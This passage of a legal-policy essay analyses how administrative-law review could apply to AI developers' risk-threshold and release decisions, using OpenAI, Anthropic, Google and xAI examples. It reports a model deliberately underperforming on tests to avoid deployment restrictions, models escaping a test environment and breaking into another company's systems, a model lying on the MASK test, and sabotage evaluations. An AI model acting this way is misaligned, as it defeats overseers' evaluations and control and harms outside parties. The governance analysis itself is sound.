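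President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked, worked roughly this way. It covered models that could substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, among other dangers. It directed the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until the department did so, the order relied mainly on a threshold of 10^26 computing operations.

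The computing power used in training is easy to measure, and a developer can estimate before training whether its model will exceed a threshold. But computing power is only a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, and developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing power. A computing threshold works better for deciding which companies must explain their risk determinations than for judging whether their explanations are sound.

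For threshold decisions, a statute could require developers to consider a few factors, such as adverse results from outside testers, signs that a test understated the model's abilities, and the harm that would follow if the finding were wrong. It could bar developers from citing competitors when they assess capability, but allow it when they choose safeguards if they publish the evidence. A regulator could then decide which tests were good enough and update the list as models improved. The developer would still decide, but it could no longer remove an inconvenient factor by editing its own policy.

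## What record would a release decision need?

A reviewer would need a record from the time of the decision to tell whether a developer had considered the right factors. An agency usually leaves such a record when it makes a rule, even if it reasons badly, because it has to follow the APA's public procedures. A company, however, can release a model after a meeting and a few internal messages. A legislature that wanted to apply the contemporaneous-reasons rule to decisions about whether a model crosses a threshold would have to specify what goes into the record, when it closes and who may read it.

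### What the record should contain

A reviewer would need at least:

- the question decided, since "does this model cross our biology threshold?" and "is it safe to release?" call for different evidence;
- the version of the safety framework in force;
- the test results, with the conditions that produced them;
- the tests that the developer did not run, and why;
- the evidence against the decision, including objections from staff, and the developer's answers;
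- the alternatives it considered, such as waiting, adding safeguards or releasing the model to a limited group; and
- the reasons for the decision, the people who made it, and the date.

The record would need to state which version of the developer's framework applied, a detail that is easy to overlook. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between February 24 and July 8. Anthropic promises to publish each version by the day it takes effect and to log the changes, so a reviewer could match a decision to the rules in force at the time. Decisions made during a rewrite are harder to judge. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, the month of its provisional finding about Astra, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that most of the old text dated from 2023.

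A test score also means little unless the reviewer knows how the testers got it. The record should identify the exact version of the model, because a developer may keep training it after the first tests. It should state how many questions the test had, how many attempts the model got, which tools it could use, and whether the testers switched off its safeguards. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions may score badly on a biology test even though it could answer them.

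### What developers already write

A system card contains some of this, but at OpenAI the Safety Advisory Group's decision and reasons stay inside the company. Staff also write the card for the public, not for the executives who approve the release. A reviewer would need to know whether the executives relied on the reasons given in the card.

Anthropic also publishes a broader document, the Risk Report, every three to six months. It describes the threats the company considered, the test results and other evidence for each model, the safeguards, and why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision after receiving the draft and comments from staff. They then share all of this with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the company's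 directors. If Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models, the board and the Trust must also approve the report.

Anthropic therefore already assembles much of what a reviewer would want, but each Risk Report covers all the company's public models as of one date, not a single release. The company publishes a separate analysis if it considers a new model significantly more capable than its earlier ones. Its analysis of a smaller advance may not appear until the next report. Anthropic also acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so a reviewer would have to rely more on the reasons in the record.

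In a safety case, a developer argues step by step, with evidence for each step, that its system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as energy and transport began using safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s cast doubt on the older approach of following fixed design rules. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into an objective, an argument that the system meets it, the evidence, and the scope within which the argument holds. In their sketch of a case for an AI model, the objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event killing 1,000 or more people below one in ten million a year. The developer must start by assuming that the system is unsafe.

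In one respect, a safety case requires more than hard-look review would. Buhl and colleagues want the developer to justify the framework by explaining why a model below its thresholds is safe enough. A reviewer who only enforced the framework would accept the thresholds without asking for that explanation.

A statement of reasons explains why particular people made a decision, which a safety case can leave out because it only has to support a conclusion. A safety team could write an excellent safety case for executives who had already decided to release the model because a rival was about to launch one. The executives should therefore sign a short statement of whether they relied on the safety case and what else they relied on.

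Work on safety cases for advanced AI is at an early stage, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) call the debate "nascent" in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The company described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

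OpenAI's guidelines include a formal way to disagree, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Another team member writes a dissent, looking for holes in the safety case and giving an independent view of the risk. The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

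*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three*, in The Indian Express, pointed out that these guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. In November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. If the company extended the written dissent to those reviews, it would have one of the most useful parts of a release record.

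### An invented example

Suppose a developer's framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that scores 70% or more on a test of practical virology. In March a new model scores 62%, so the company's executives find that it is below the threshold and release it. In May outside testers give the model more attempts and better software tools, and it scores 74%. The company replies that the release was safe anyway because a filter blocks dangerous biology questions, though nobody had mentioned the filter in March.

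| Reason or evidence | Review of the March decision | A new decision in May |
|---|---|---|
| The 62% score | Counts, as the reason given | Counts, but the company must explain why the later score was higher |
| A fuller explanation of why the company trusted the first test | Counts if it matches the reasoning in March | Counts |
| The 74% score | Does not count against the company, unless it had reason to expect such a result | Counts, and the company must address it |
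| The filter | Does not count, even if it was already working | Counts as a safeguard, if the company shows that it works |

The March decision might have been reasonable even though the later test contradicted it. The reviewer would ask whether 62% was good enough evidence at the time. If the test had 100 questions, randomly sampled from those that could test the skill, the standard error would be the square root of 0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 100, or about 4.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 52% to 72%, so the model's true score could have been above the threshold. With 400 questions, the interval would be about 57% to 67%.

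Users might also get more out of the model than the testers did, and a larger test would not solve that problem. OpenAI treats its own results as a lower bound for this reason. The company's decision might survive review if it had explained in March why better tools were unlikely to add eight points. If it had written only that 62 is less than 70, the reviewer could find that it had ignored an important aspect of the problem.

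The filter cannot support the March decision because the executives did not rely on it. It also would not support their finding that the model lacked a dangerous ability, because a filter can stop people from using an ability without removing it.

The company may explain its March reasoning more fully, as the Supreme Court allowed in *Regents*, but it can rely on the filter only by making a new decision. In that decision, it would have to accept that the model is over the threshold or explain why the 74% score is misleading. If it accepts the score, it must show that the filter meets the framework's requirements for a model over the threshold, and consider alternatives such as restricting access while it tests the filter.

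### When does the record close?

Courts mostly avoid this problem with agencies because they review final actions, which mark the end of an agency's decision-making and have legal consequences. A model release often has no such end point. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff a model built for long tasks, saw failures that its tests had missed, paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. During internal use alone, OpenAI therefore made at least three decisions about who could use the model.

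The developer should close a separate record whenever it lets more people use the model or weakens its protections. It would close one when employees start using the model, when outside testers get access, at general release, and before anyone can download a copy. If a single record stayed open throughout, the developer could keep adding reasons after each decision, and the contemporaneous-reasons rule would mean little. Each record could refer to earlier ones to avoid repetition. A developer might still split a release into steps so small that none seemed to need much explanation, so the reviewer should be able to consider connected steps together.

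A developer should not be able to edit a closed record secretly. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommended write-once storage for the transcripts of its AI agents, so that nobody could change them before an investigation. Developers could store decision records the same way.

The record also needs conditions that trigger a new decision. The sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues includes a margin for a year of expected improvements in prompting and supporting software, and for additional training that uses more than 10% of the computing power used for the model's initial training. Once the model goes beyond these margins, the developer has to prepare a new case. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI reconsiders its reports under EU rules at least every six months, and revises them if further training changes a model's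 capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. A six-month review alone would be too infrequent for a model that changes every few weeks, but the other conditions depend on the developer noticing a change and admitting it.

Existing documents cover the internal-use stage least well. OpenAI applies the risk assessment in its Frontier Governance Framework to internally deployed models only in some cases, for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic reviews whether certain internal deployments since the last report still look reasonable given what it has learned. This may help the company correct a mistake, but a reviewer would also have to judge whether each decision was reasonable given the information available at the time, which would require a record from that date.

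### Staff disagreement

Agencies can usually keep drafts and staff recommendations out of the record, but the same exclusion would do more harm at an AI developer. An agency's critics can submit their own studies during the comment period, so a good deal of contrary evidence gets into the record anyway. Before a model's release, the developer's employees and a few outside testers may be the only people who know about a problem.

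A legislature could keep early drafts and casual messages out of the record but require the developer to include test results, final staff assessments and any objection that an employee chooses to file. Employees who file formal objections know that others will read them, so including those objections should do little to discourage frank discussion in drafts and messages. If the developer assigns someone to argue against release, that person may be less forceful than someone who really disagrees, so other employees need a way to object too.

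Employees also need to believe that objecting is safe. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases program. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the company's handling of the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The blogger thezvi reported in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns. Whoever is right, employees who are unsure what the company will tolerate may keep their doubts out of the record. Anthropic lets staff report suspected violations of its policy anonymously. Developers could accept objections to a release anonymously too, although colleagues in a small team might easily guess who wrote a technical one.

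Outside evaluators have already had to negotiate over publishing what employees tell them. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, put a team of six inside the company for four months. Apollo's terms, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, bar it from publishing information based on employee discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

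### Trade secrets and dangerous details

Developers have good reasons to withhold part of the record from the public. That part might contain trade secrets, questions from a biology test or a method for getting past a safeguard. Anthropic allows itself to redact such material from its Risk Reports, but promises to mark every redaction and to try to give a brief reason. In its first Risk Report, from February 2026, Anthropic withheld an appendix, including its title.

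A developer could file the full record confidentially with a reviewer and publish a shorter version. METR has worked in roughly this way. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed part of that first report, drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark the conclusions that depended on nonpublic evidence.

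Anthropic has committed to an outside review of a report only when two conditions are met. First, the report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes as a very high bar. Second, Anthropic's executives, board or Trust decide that the redactions are so significant that readers of the public version could not judge the conclusions for themselves. The Trust can also request a review at other times. A law that required a confidential filing for every decision about whether a model crosses a threshold would not leave this choice to the company.

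Confidential filing would let a reviewer check the developer's reasons, but other scientists could not point out mistakes in evidence they had not seen. The files would also attract thieves and foreign intelligence services. It might be safer for the reviewer to inspect the most dangerous details at the company than to keep a copy.

### Would developers just produce more paperwork?

A developer might respond to these requirements by writing longer documents without making better decisions, and the studies of federal agencies cannot rule this out. Critics have similarly accused safety cases of giving false assurance. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this criticism, and also that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

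In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge let serious safety problems persist despite formal compliance. They still recommend more documentation, but they want companies to record how and why they traded one risk against another, so that the paperwork reflects real thought about safety.

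A long list of required topics may not achieve this. Thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* welcomed OpenAI's guidelines but doubted that completing every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Executives would find it harder to answer by rote if they had to identify the strongest evidence against their decision and explain why it did not change their minds. They should also have to say which reasons settled the matter, which would discourage them from listing every possible justification. The explanation could be a few pages long, with the test reports attached.

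The fear of lawsuits is harder to deal with. Kierans and colleagues argue that good documentation reduces a responsible developer's liability. But it could increase liability for a company that recorded a warning and released the model anyway, so its lawyers might tell staff not to put warnings in writing. A legislature could restrict the use of the record in lawsuits, but that would make negligence harder for victims to prove.

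In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches before he resigned, thinks specific rules and new laws are not enough without a change of culture. His view deserves weight because he wrote the kind of document a reviewer would read. Although required records cannot make executives care about a warning, they can make it harder for executives to claim later that nobody gave one.

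### What if the late reason is true?

Under the contemporaneous-reasons rule, the executives in the invented example could still rely on the filter by making a new decision. This matters because the filter might work, and withdrawing the model just because they had not mentioned it would then take a useful product from customers and protect nobody. An agency may need years to make a new decision, but a developer could do it much faster. OpenAI needed only a few days of testing to reach its provisional finding about Astra.

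A company that receives a warning, such as the 74% score, should not wait for a complete record before it restricts access. It can explain afterward, as long as it notes when it learned the result and what it did. But a reassuring reason produced after the release should not excuse the decision to release the model, however quickly the company produces it. Even if the filter protected everyone, the executives released the model without considering what would happen if their test was wrong. They could do the same with the next model, which might not have a filter that works.

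## How would real developer decisions fare under the test?

No court has applied the *State Farm* test to a developer's decision about whether a model crossed a risk threshold, but OpenAI has explained some of its decisions in enough detail to suggest what a reviewer would ask. In 2026 the company made a cautious finding about one model's hacking ability, ruled out another danger from that model, and did not answer critics about two others. Its public documents may omit reasons that its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) considered, so a reviewer with the full record might reach different conclusions.

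### A cautious finding about hacking

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs computer code. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). A model reaches that level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this but could not rule it out.

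OpenAI had studied past attacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each one required three skills: finding advanced security flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It used one test for each skill.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | Solve professional-level hacking puzzles | About the same | About the same |
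| CVE-Bench | Find and exploit real flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range | Carry out a multi-step attack on a simulated network | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |

OpenAI explained the weaknesses of each test. The simulated networks, for instance, were less cluttered than real ones and lacked defenders who might notice an attack. OpenAI therefore considered a pass on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High finding. It also disclosed a contrary result from the security company Irregular, which found that the model could not solve any of the challenges in another test of multi-stage attacks.

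This explanation would probably survive hard-look review, since OpenAI dealt with the contrary evidence and said why it chose caution. The CVE-Bench result might still puzzle a reviewer. OpenAI had found the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, too inconsistent to count as High, and it used CVE-Bench to test consistency. But it ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference between 87% and 90% is about three attempts out of 102. The much larger improvement on the Cyber Range supports the finding better.

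### Did the finding require more safeguards?

Critics objected to what OpenAI did after making the finding. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misuse by outsiders. It also requires safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research.

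The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI violated California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

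OpenAI did monitor its employees' use of the model, but only after the fact. It acknowledged in the system card that this monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a Safeguards Report, the document in which it assesses whether its protections are adequate. It argued that it did not need to meet that standard. It said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

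OpenAI published this reason with the model, so the contemporaneous-reasons rule would not exclude it from a review of the release, though it might from a review of OpenAI's internal use. The disputed duty applied to large-scale internal deployment, which could have begun weeks earlier. If OpenAI settled on its interpretation only while preparing for the launch, that was too late to justify the internal deployment.

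The framework's text gives OpenAI some support. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the column describing the risk, where OpenAI warned that an autonomous model able to bypass its technical safeguards could compromise its control over every other risk. Under the framework, staff are also supposed to choose safeguards by first identifying how a harm could occur. On this view, guarding against a danger the model could not pose would make little sense.

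But the next column, which lists the required safeguards, does not mention autonomy. An appendix also undermines OpenAI's interpretation. It lists the claims the company can use to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient, including that the model lacks autonomous capability. At the High level, the table of thresholds requires these safeguards only for cybersecurity. If models without autonomy were already exempt, OpenAI would have had little reason to include that claim. The more natural reading is that the company could rely on a lack of autonomy but had to prove it as part of the safeguards assessment.

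A third passage could support either side. The framework's entry on long-range autonomy lists, as a "potential response," a misalignment report for any model with High or Critical capabilities. This could mean all such models or only the autonomous ones.

Outside readers mostly agreed with the Midas Project. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the wording seemed unambiguous to him. The Midas Project's own account, Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. An earlier blog post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had also said that the High cyber level would trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, but only "probably", so OpenAI did not invent the ambiguity for the launch, although it resolved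 it in a way that suited the company.

### When agencies interpret their own rules

Judges face a similar problem when an agency interprets its own regulation. The leading case is *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019). James Kisor, a Marine who had fought in Vietnam, asked the Department of Veterans Affairs for disability benefits for post-traumatic stress disorder. The department refused in the 1980s because he had no diagnosis. It later granted benefits from 2006, but not for the earlier years.

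A regulation allowed the department to reconsider an old claim if it received "relevant" service records that it had not seen before. Kisor supplied records of his combat service. The department decided they were not relevant, because it had never denied that he was in combat. A federal appeals court thought "relevant" was ambiguous and deferred to the department's interpretation.

The Supreme Court voted five to four against abolishing this kind of deference. But all nine justices agreed that the appeals court had deferred too quickly, and they sent the case back. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a court should accept an agency's interpretation only if it meets several conditions. The table applies these conditions to OpenAI's interpretation, though no current law requires this.

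| Condition | OpenAI's interpretation |
|---|---|
| The rule is still ambiguous after a close study of its text, structure, history and purpose. | Possibly. The description of the risk supports OpenAI, but the list of safeguards and the appendix do not. |
| The interpretation is reasonable. | Arguably, because it ties the safeguard to the danger. |
| It is the agency's official position. | Yes, OpenAI published it in the system card. |
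| It draws on the agency's expertise. | Partly. How autonomy affects the danger is a technical question, but what the framework requires is mainly a matter of wording. |
| It is a fair and considered judgment, not a convenient excuse or an unfair surprise. | Doubtful. OpenAI announced it with the first model to which the duty could apply. |

If an interpretation fails these conditions, the court works out the best meaning itself, and the agency can still win. When Kisor's case returned to the appeals court, the judges found the regulation clear and ruled against him again.

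A developer has a weaker claim to this deference than an agency. Courts presume that Congress wanted the agency to fill gaps in its own regulations, but no legislature has given OpenAI that role. Critics of the doctrine have long warned that an agency could write a vague rule and decide later what it means. A company could do this more easily, because it can write its framework without public comment. In contract cases, courts often do the opposite and read an unclear term against the party that drafted it. A reviewer who did the same would give developers a reason to write clearly.

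Clear wording can prevent some of these disputes, though not all. According to Gallagher, xAI's 2025 framework barred deployment of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK test. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on it. The company argued that the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. If the rule contained no exception for coding models, a court could not defer to xAI's interpretation under *Kisor*, which allows deference only when a rule is ambiguous.

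### Was the model autonomous?

Even on its own reading of the framework, OpenAI needed a basis for concluding that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and no settled threshold, and that it relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench. Several days after the release, a spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the SAG, had confirmed the conclusion. A reviewer could count the experts' judgment if they made it before the release, but would need to see a record of it.

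The published evidence was mixed. Irregular's testers sometimes had to restart the model because it had given up or asked for hints, which suggests limited autonomy. The model also failed the Cyber Range scenarios that demanded the most skill at evading defenses. But OpenAI thought the model's performance across the scenarios suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's AI testing center, CAISI, saw the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. The Midas Project added that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

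OpenAI also used two different standards of proof. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but treated it as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence of autonomy. OpenAI did not explain this difference in the system card. It might be justified, because the framework's definition of long-range autonomy includes tricking people when an attack requires it, and a model could do well on a simulated network without being able to do that.

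A reviewer would be most likely to send back this part of the decision. In *State Farm* terms, OpenAI did not connect the facts it had found to its choice, because it never explained why weak evidence justified caution on one question and not on the other. The reviewer could accept the same finding if OpenAI explained it better, and would not have to decide whether the model was autonomous.

### Ruling out self-improvement

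In the same system card, OpenAI found that GPT-5.3-Codex had not reached the High level in AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches that level if its impact, compared with what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024, equals that of giving each of them a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant.

OpenAI wrote only that the model's results on two tests "indicate we can rule out High". In the first test, the model tried to reproduce changes that engineers had made to a large internal codebase, and hidden checks determined whether each change worked. It scored close to GPT-5.2-Codex. The second test contained 20 problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. The model had to find the cause of each from old code, logs and experimental data, and it did slightly worse than GPT-5.2-Codex.

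The results are some evidence that the new model was no better at research than the old one, but they would not be enough if OpenAI had underestimated the old one. Each problem in the second test is also worth five percentage points, so a slightly lower score may reflect a single wrong answer.

A more basic problem is that the threshold concerns the model's effect on researchers, but both tests measured what it could do by itself. A model that often fails a difficult problem alone might still save a researcher hours by writing routine code. OpenAI could have measured how much work its researchers finished with and without the model, or at least explained why the two tests were an adequate substitute. The omission stands out because OpenAI had discussed the limits of its cybersecurity tests at length.

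The system card also contains evidence that OpenAI did not address in this finding. Apollo Research tested whether the model could sabotage another AI model by retraining it, for example by inserting a hidden flaw. Counting its best result in ten attempts, GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 0.88 out of 1.00, up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. It also outperformed human experts in machine learning. Apollo warned that such gains might weaken safety arguments based on a model's lack of capability.

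OpenAI could reply that these were short tasks in a simplified setting, and that the testers had told the model to commit sabotage. It made those points when discussing sabotage, but did not say what the results meant for self-improvement. Those results are the card's best evidence that the model had become better at technical AI work than the two internal tests suggested.

Apollo also found that the model sometimes did badly on purpose on knowledge tests, such as questions about biology or chemistry. In some cases it had reasoned that a low score would help it avoid restrictions on its deployment. Deliberate failure makes a model look less capable, so it casts more doubt on a finding that a model is below a threshold than on a finding that it is above one. OpenAI's framework calls for either a testing method that overcomes this problem or a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.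 When assessing thresholds, the company counted refusals as correct answers, but this does not adjust for deliberately wrong answers.

None of this shows that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High. A model that roughly matched its predecessor on realistic internal tasks may well have been below the threshold, and the internal Capabilities Report may have dealt with Apollo's results. On the public explanation alone, a reviewer could find that OpenAI had overlooked an important aspect of the problem, the difference between passing a test and helping a researcher. The last *State Farm* ground, implausibility, would not apply, because expertise could explain OpenAI's finding.

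The first ground, reliance on an improper factor such as the cost of a delay, is much harder to check. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety policy, said that its old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher notes that Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions. A reviewer could rarely detect such pressure in a document that discusses only test scores.

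### Google's changing explanation

A developer can also avoid deciding whether an updated model crosses a threshold by concluding that it does not need new tests. On February 12, 2026, Google released a new version of Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode that spends longer on reasoning. It scored 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promised in its safety framework to run new evaluations for an update with "a material increase in performance".

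The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. After a follow-up question, the spokesperson added that Google had carried out further safety evaluations and confirmed that the release was safe. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the newer model all along, but her account includes no confirmation from Google.

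Under the contemporaneous-reasons rule, the second answer would help Google only if it had finished the extra evaluations before the release and had relied on them. The first answer would need more explanation, because a score that rises by more than 50 points looks like a material increase whichever model produced it. Google might have had a good reply, for example that the benchmark measures puzzle-solving and has little to do with dangerous abilities.

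### When a developer makes no decision

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released and treated as High in cybersecurity. The other was a more capable, unreleased model. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that several experts believed the models had reached the Critical level.

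A model reaches that level under OpenAI's framework if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading covered the incident. But he conceded to Nolan that the wording left room for argument, because it was unclear whether the flaws the models had used were severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the Critical level. It promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers.

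OpenAI answered part of the question on August 7, when it said that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at High rather than Critical, and that Astra, the model it then thought might be Critical, was not involved in the incident. It did not give a level for the unreleased model that was involved. Astra later became the first model that OpenAI designated as Critical, which implies that OpenAI had not designated either model involved in the incident as Critical.

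### Why courts seldom review inaction

A critic of OpenAI's silence in July would have had no decision to challenge. Courts have the same difficulty when an agency does nothing, because it may leave no reasons and no record. Section 706(1) of the APA lets a court "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed", but the Supreme Court has interpreted it narrowly.

The main case is *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (*SUWA*, 2004). Federal law required the Bureau of Land Management to keep certain areas of Utah suitable for preservation as wilderness. Environmental groups sued, claiming that the Bureau was letting off-road vehicles damage those areas. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a court can order an agency only to take a discrete action that the law requires. The Bureau had to protect the land, but the statute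 let it decide how. A judge who enforced such a general duty would end up supervising the agency's daily work.

The groups also pointed out that the Bureau had promised in a land use plan to monitor vehicles in one area. The Court held that this was a statement of what the Bureau intended to do, not a commitment that a judge could enforce. A safety framework contains many similar statements. Like *Heckler*, which concerned refusals to enforce the law, *SUWA* protects an agency's freedom to decide which problems to deal with first.

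Even when an agency has a clear duty to decide something, a court can usually order it to decide but not tell it what to conclude. Delay is also hard to challenge unless Congress has set a deadline. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held in 1984 that delay is less acceptable when human health is at stake, but that judges should also consider the agency's other priorities.

If *SUWA* applied to developers, critics could point to one fairly specific duty in OpenAI's framework, the duty to test every covered model before deployment. It extends to important AI agents that the company uses only internally, if they are substantially more capable than earlier systems. But the framework does not require a new capability finding after an incident. The SAG "retains discretion" over when to request deeper tests of a model that may be approaching Critical, and OpenAI "can" ask for an urgent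 review when a severe risk develops quickly. A reviewer following *SUWA* probably could not order either step.

Critics might have had a stronger case about the released model under the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI uses to comply with California law. In it, OpenAI promises to record why a model's risks are acceptable and to identify the foreseeable conditions that could undermine this justification. A reviewer could ask to see the justification for GPT-5.6 Sol and ask whether OpenAI had reconsidered it after the model attacked another company. The framework covers only some internal deployments, so it might not have helped critics with the unreleased model.

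A developer can leave a label unchanged and still act on the danger. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately suspended some research uses of its most advanced models after the incident, especially those that could run code or reach the internet. It then resumed the work case by case under stricter controls. It also paused one stage of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. A regulator might reasonably prefer that staff fix the test environment before they argue about a definition.

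But the label itself mattered, because a Critical finding triggered OpenAI's promise to halt development. Its treatment of Astra shows how uncertain that promise was. In February, OpenAI applied the High safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex because it could not rule out the High level. In August, it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, but it suspended only some of the work on the model and let training that met the new controls continue.

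OpenAI could argue that the halt would have lasted only until it had specified safeguards for the Critical level, and that its new controls met that condition. It had begun to require stronger isolation of risky work and faster alerts about suspicious behavior. Staff had to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind was false. But OpenAI had not yet added these measures to the framework. A reviewer would want to know which document set the Critical standard and when the company adopted it.

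A reviewer could also test OpenAI's silence in July against its September finding. OpenAI based that finding partly on expert assessments in which Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The company evidently thought this satisfied the words "many" systems and "all severity levels". If the July incident involved comparable abilities, OpenAI would need to explain why it did not reach the same conclusion then. The explanation might be that the earlier models had found less serious flaws.

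### What the test catches and misses

Hard-look review catches gaps that an outsider can find by comparing parts of a developer's explanation. A reviewer would not need hacking expertise to see that OpenAI had used two standards of proof for GPT-5.3-Codex, or that it had not discussed Apollo's results when it ruled out self-improvement. Neither gap shows that the model was dangerous, and neither does the July incident, which involved different models five months later.

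The test works much less well when a developer makes no decision. A legislature could deal with this by requiring a written finding within a fixed time after a serious incident. The developer could still conclude that its model was below the threshold, but it would have to give reasons that a reviewer could examine.

Weak rules are another problem, because a developer can follow them exactly and explain its decisions well. Gallagher reports that Anthropic published a separate framework just before SB 53 took effect. The framework set out risk levels but attached no binding safeguards to them, and Anthropic's more detailed promises remained in a voluntary policy. She expects an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with the framework, because the company had designed it to be easy to satisfy.

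Developers that disclose more can also fare worse under the test. Almost every criticism of GPT-5.3-Codex relies on something OpenAI disclosed, including Apollo's results, the lack of good autonomy tests and the limits of its internal monitoring. If OpenAI had published a page of favorable scores instead, a reviewer who relied on public documents would have found less to question. The reviewer would therefore need the internal record from every developer, including those that publish little.

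## How do federal agencies review self-regulatory organizations?

A regulator could obtain a developer's full internal record and still accept the developer's conclusions without checking them. Federal agencies face the same temptation when they supervise self-regulatory organizations (SROs), private bodies that make and enforce rules for their industries. Congress has given such bodies a large part in regulating securities trading, the power grid and horse racing, and has assigned a federal agency to check the work of each. Because the APA applies to the agency, a court can review whether the agency properly examined the private body's reasoning.

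### How the SEC supervises private regulators

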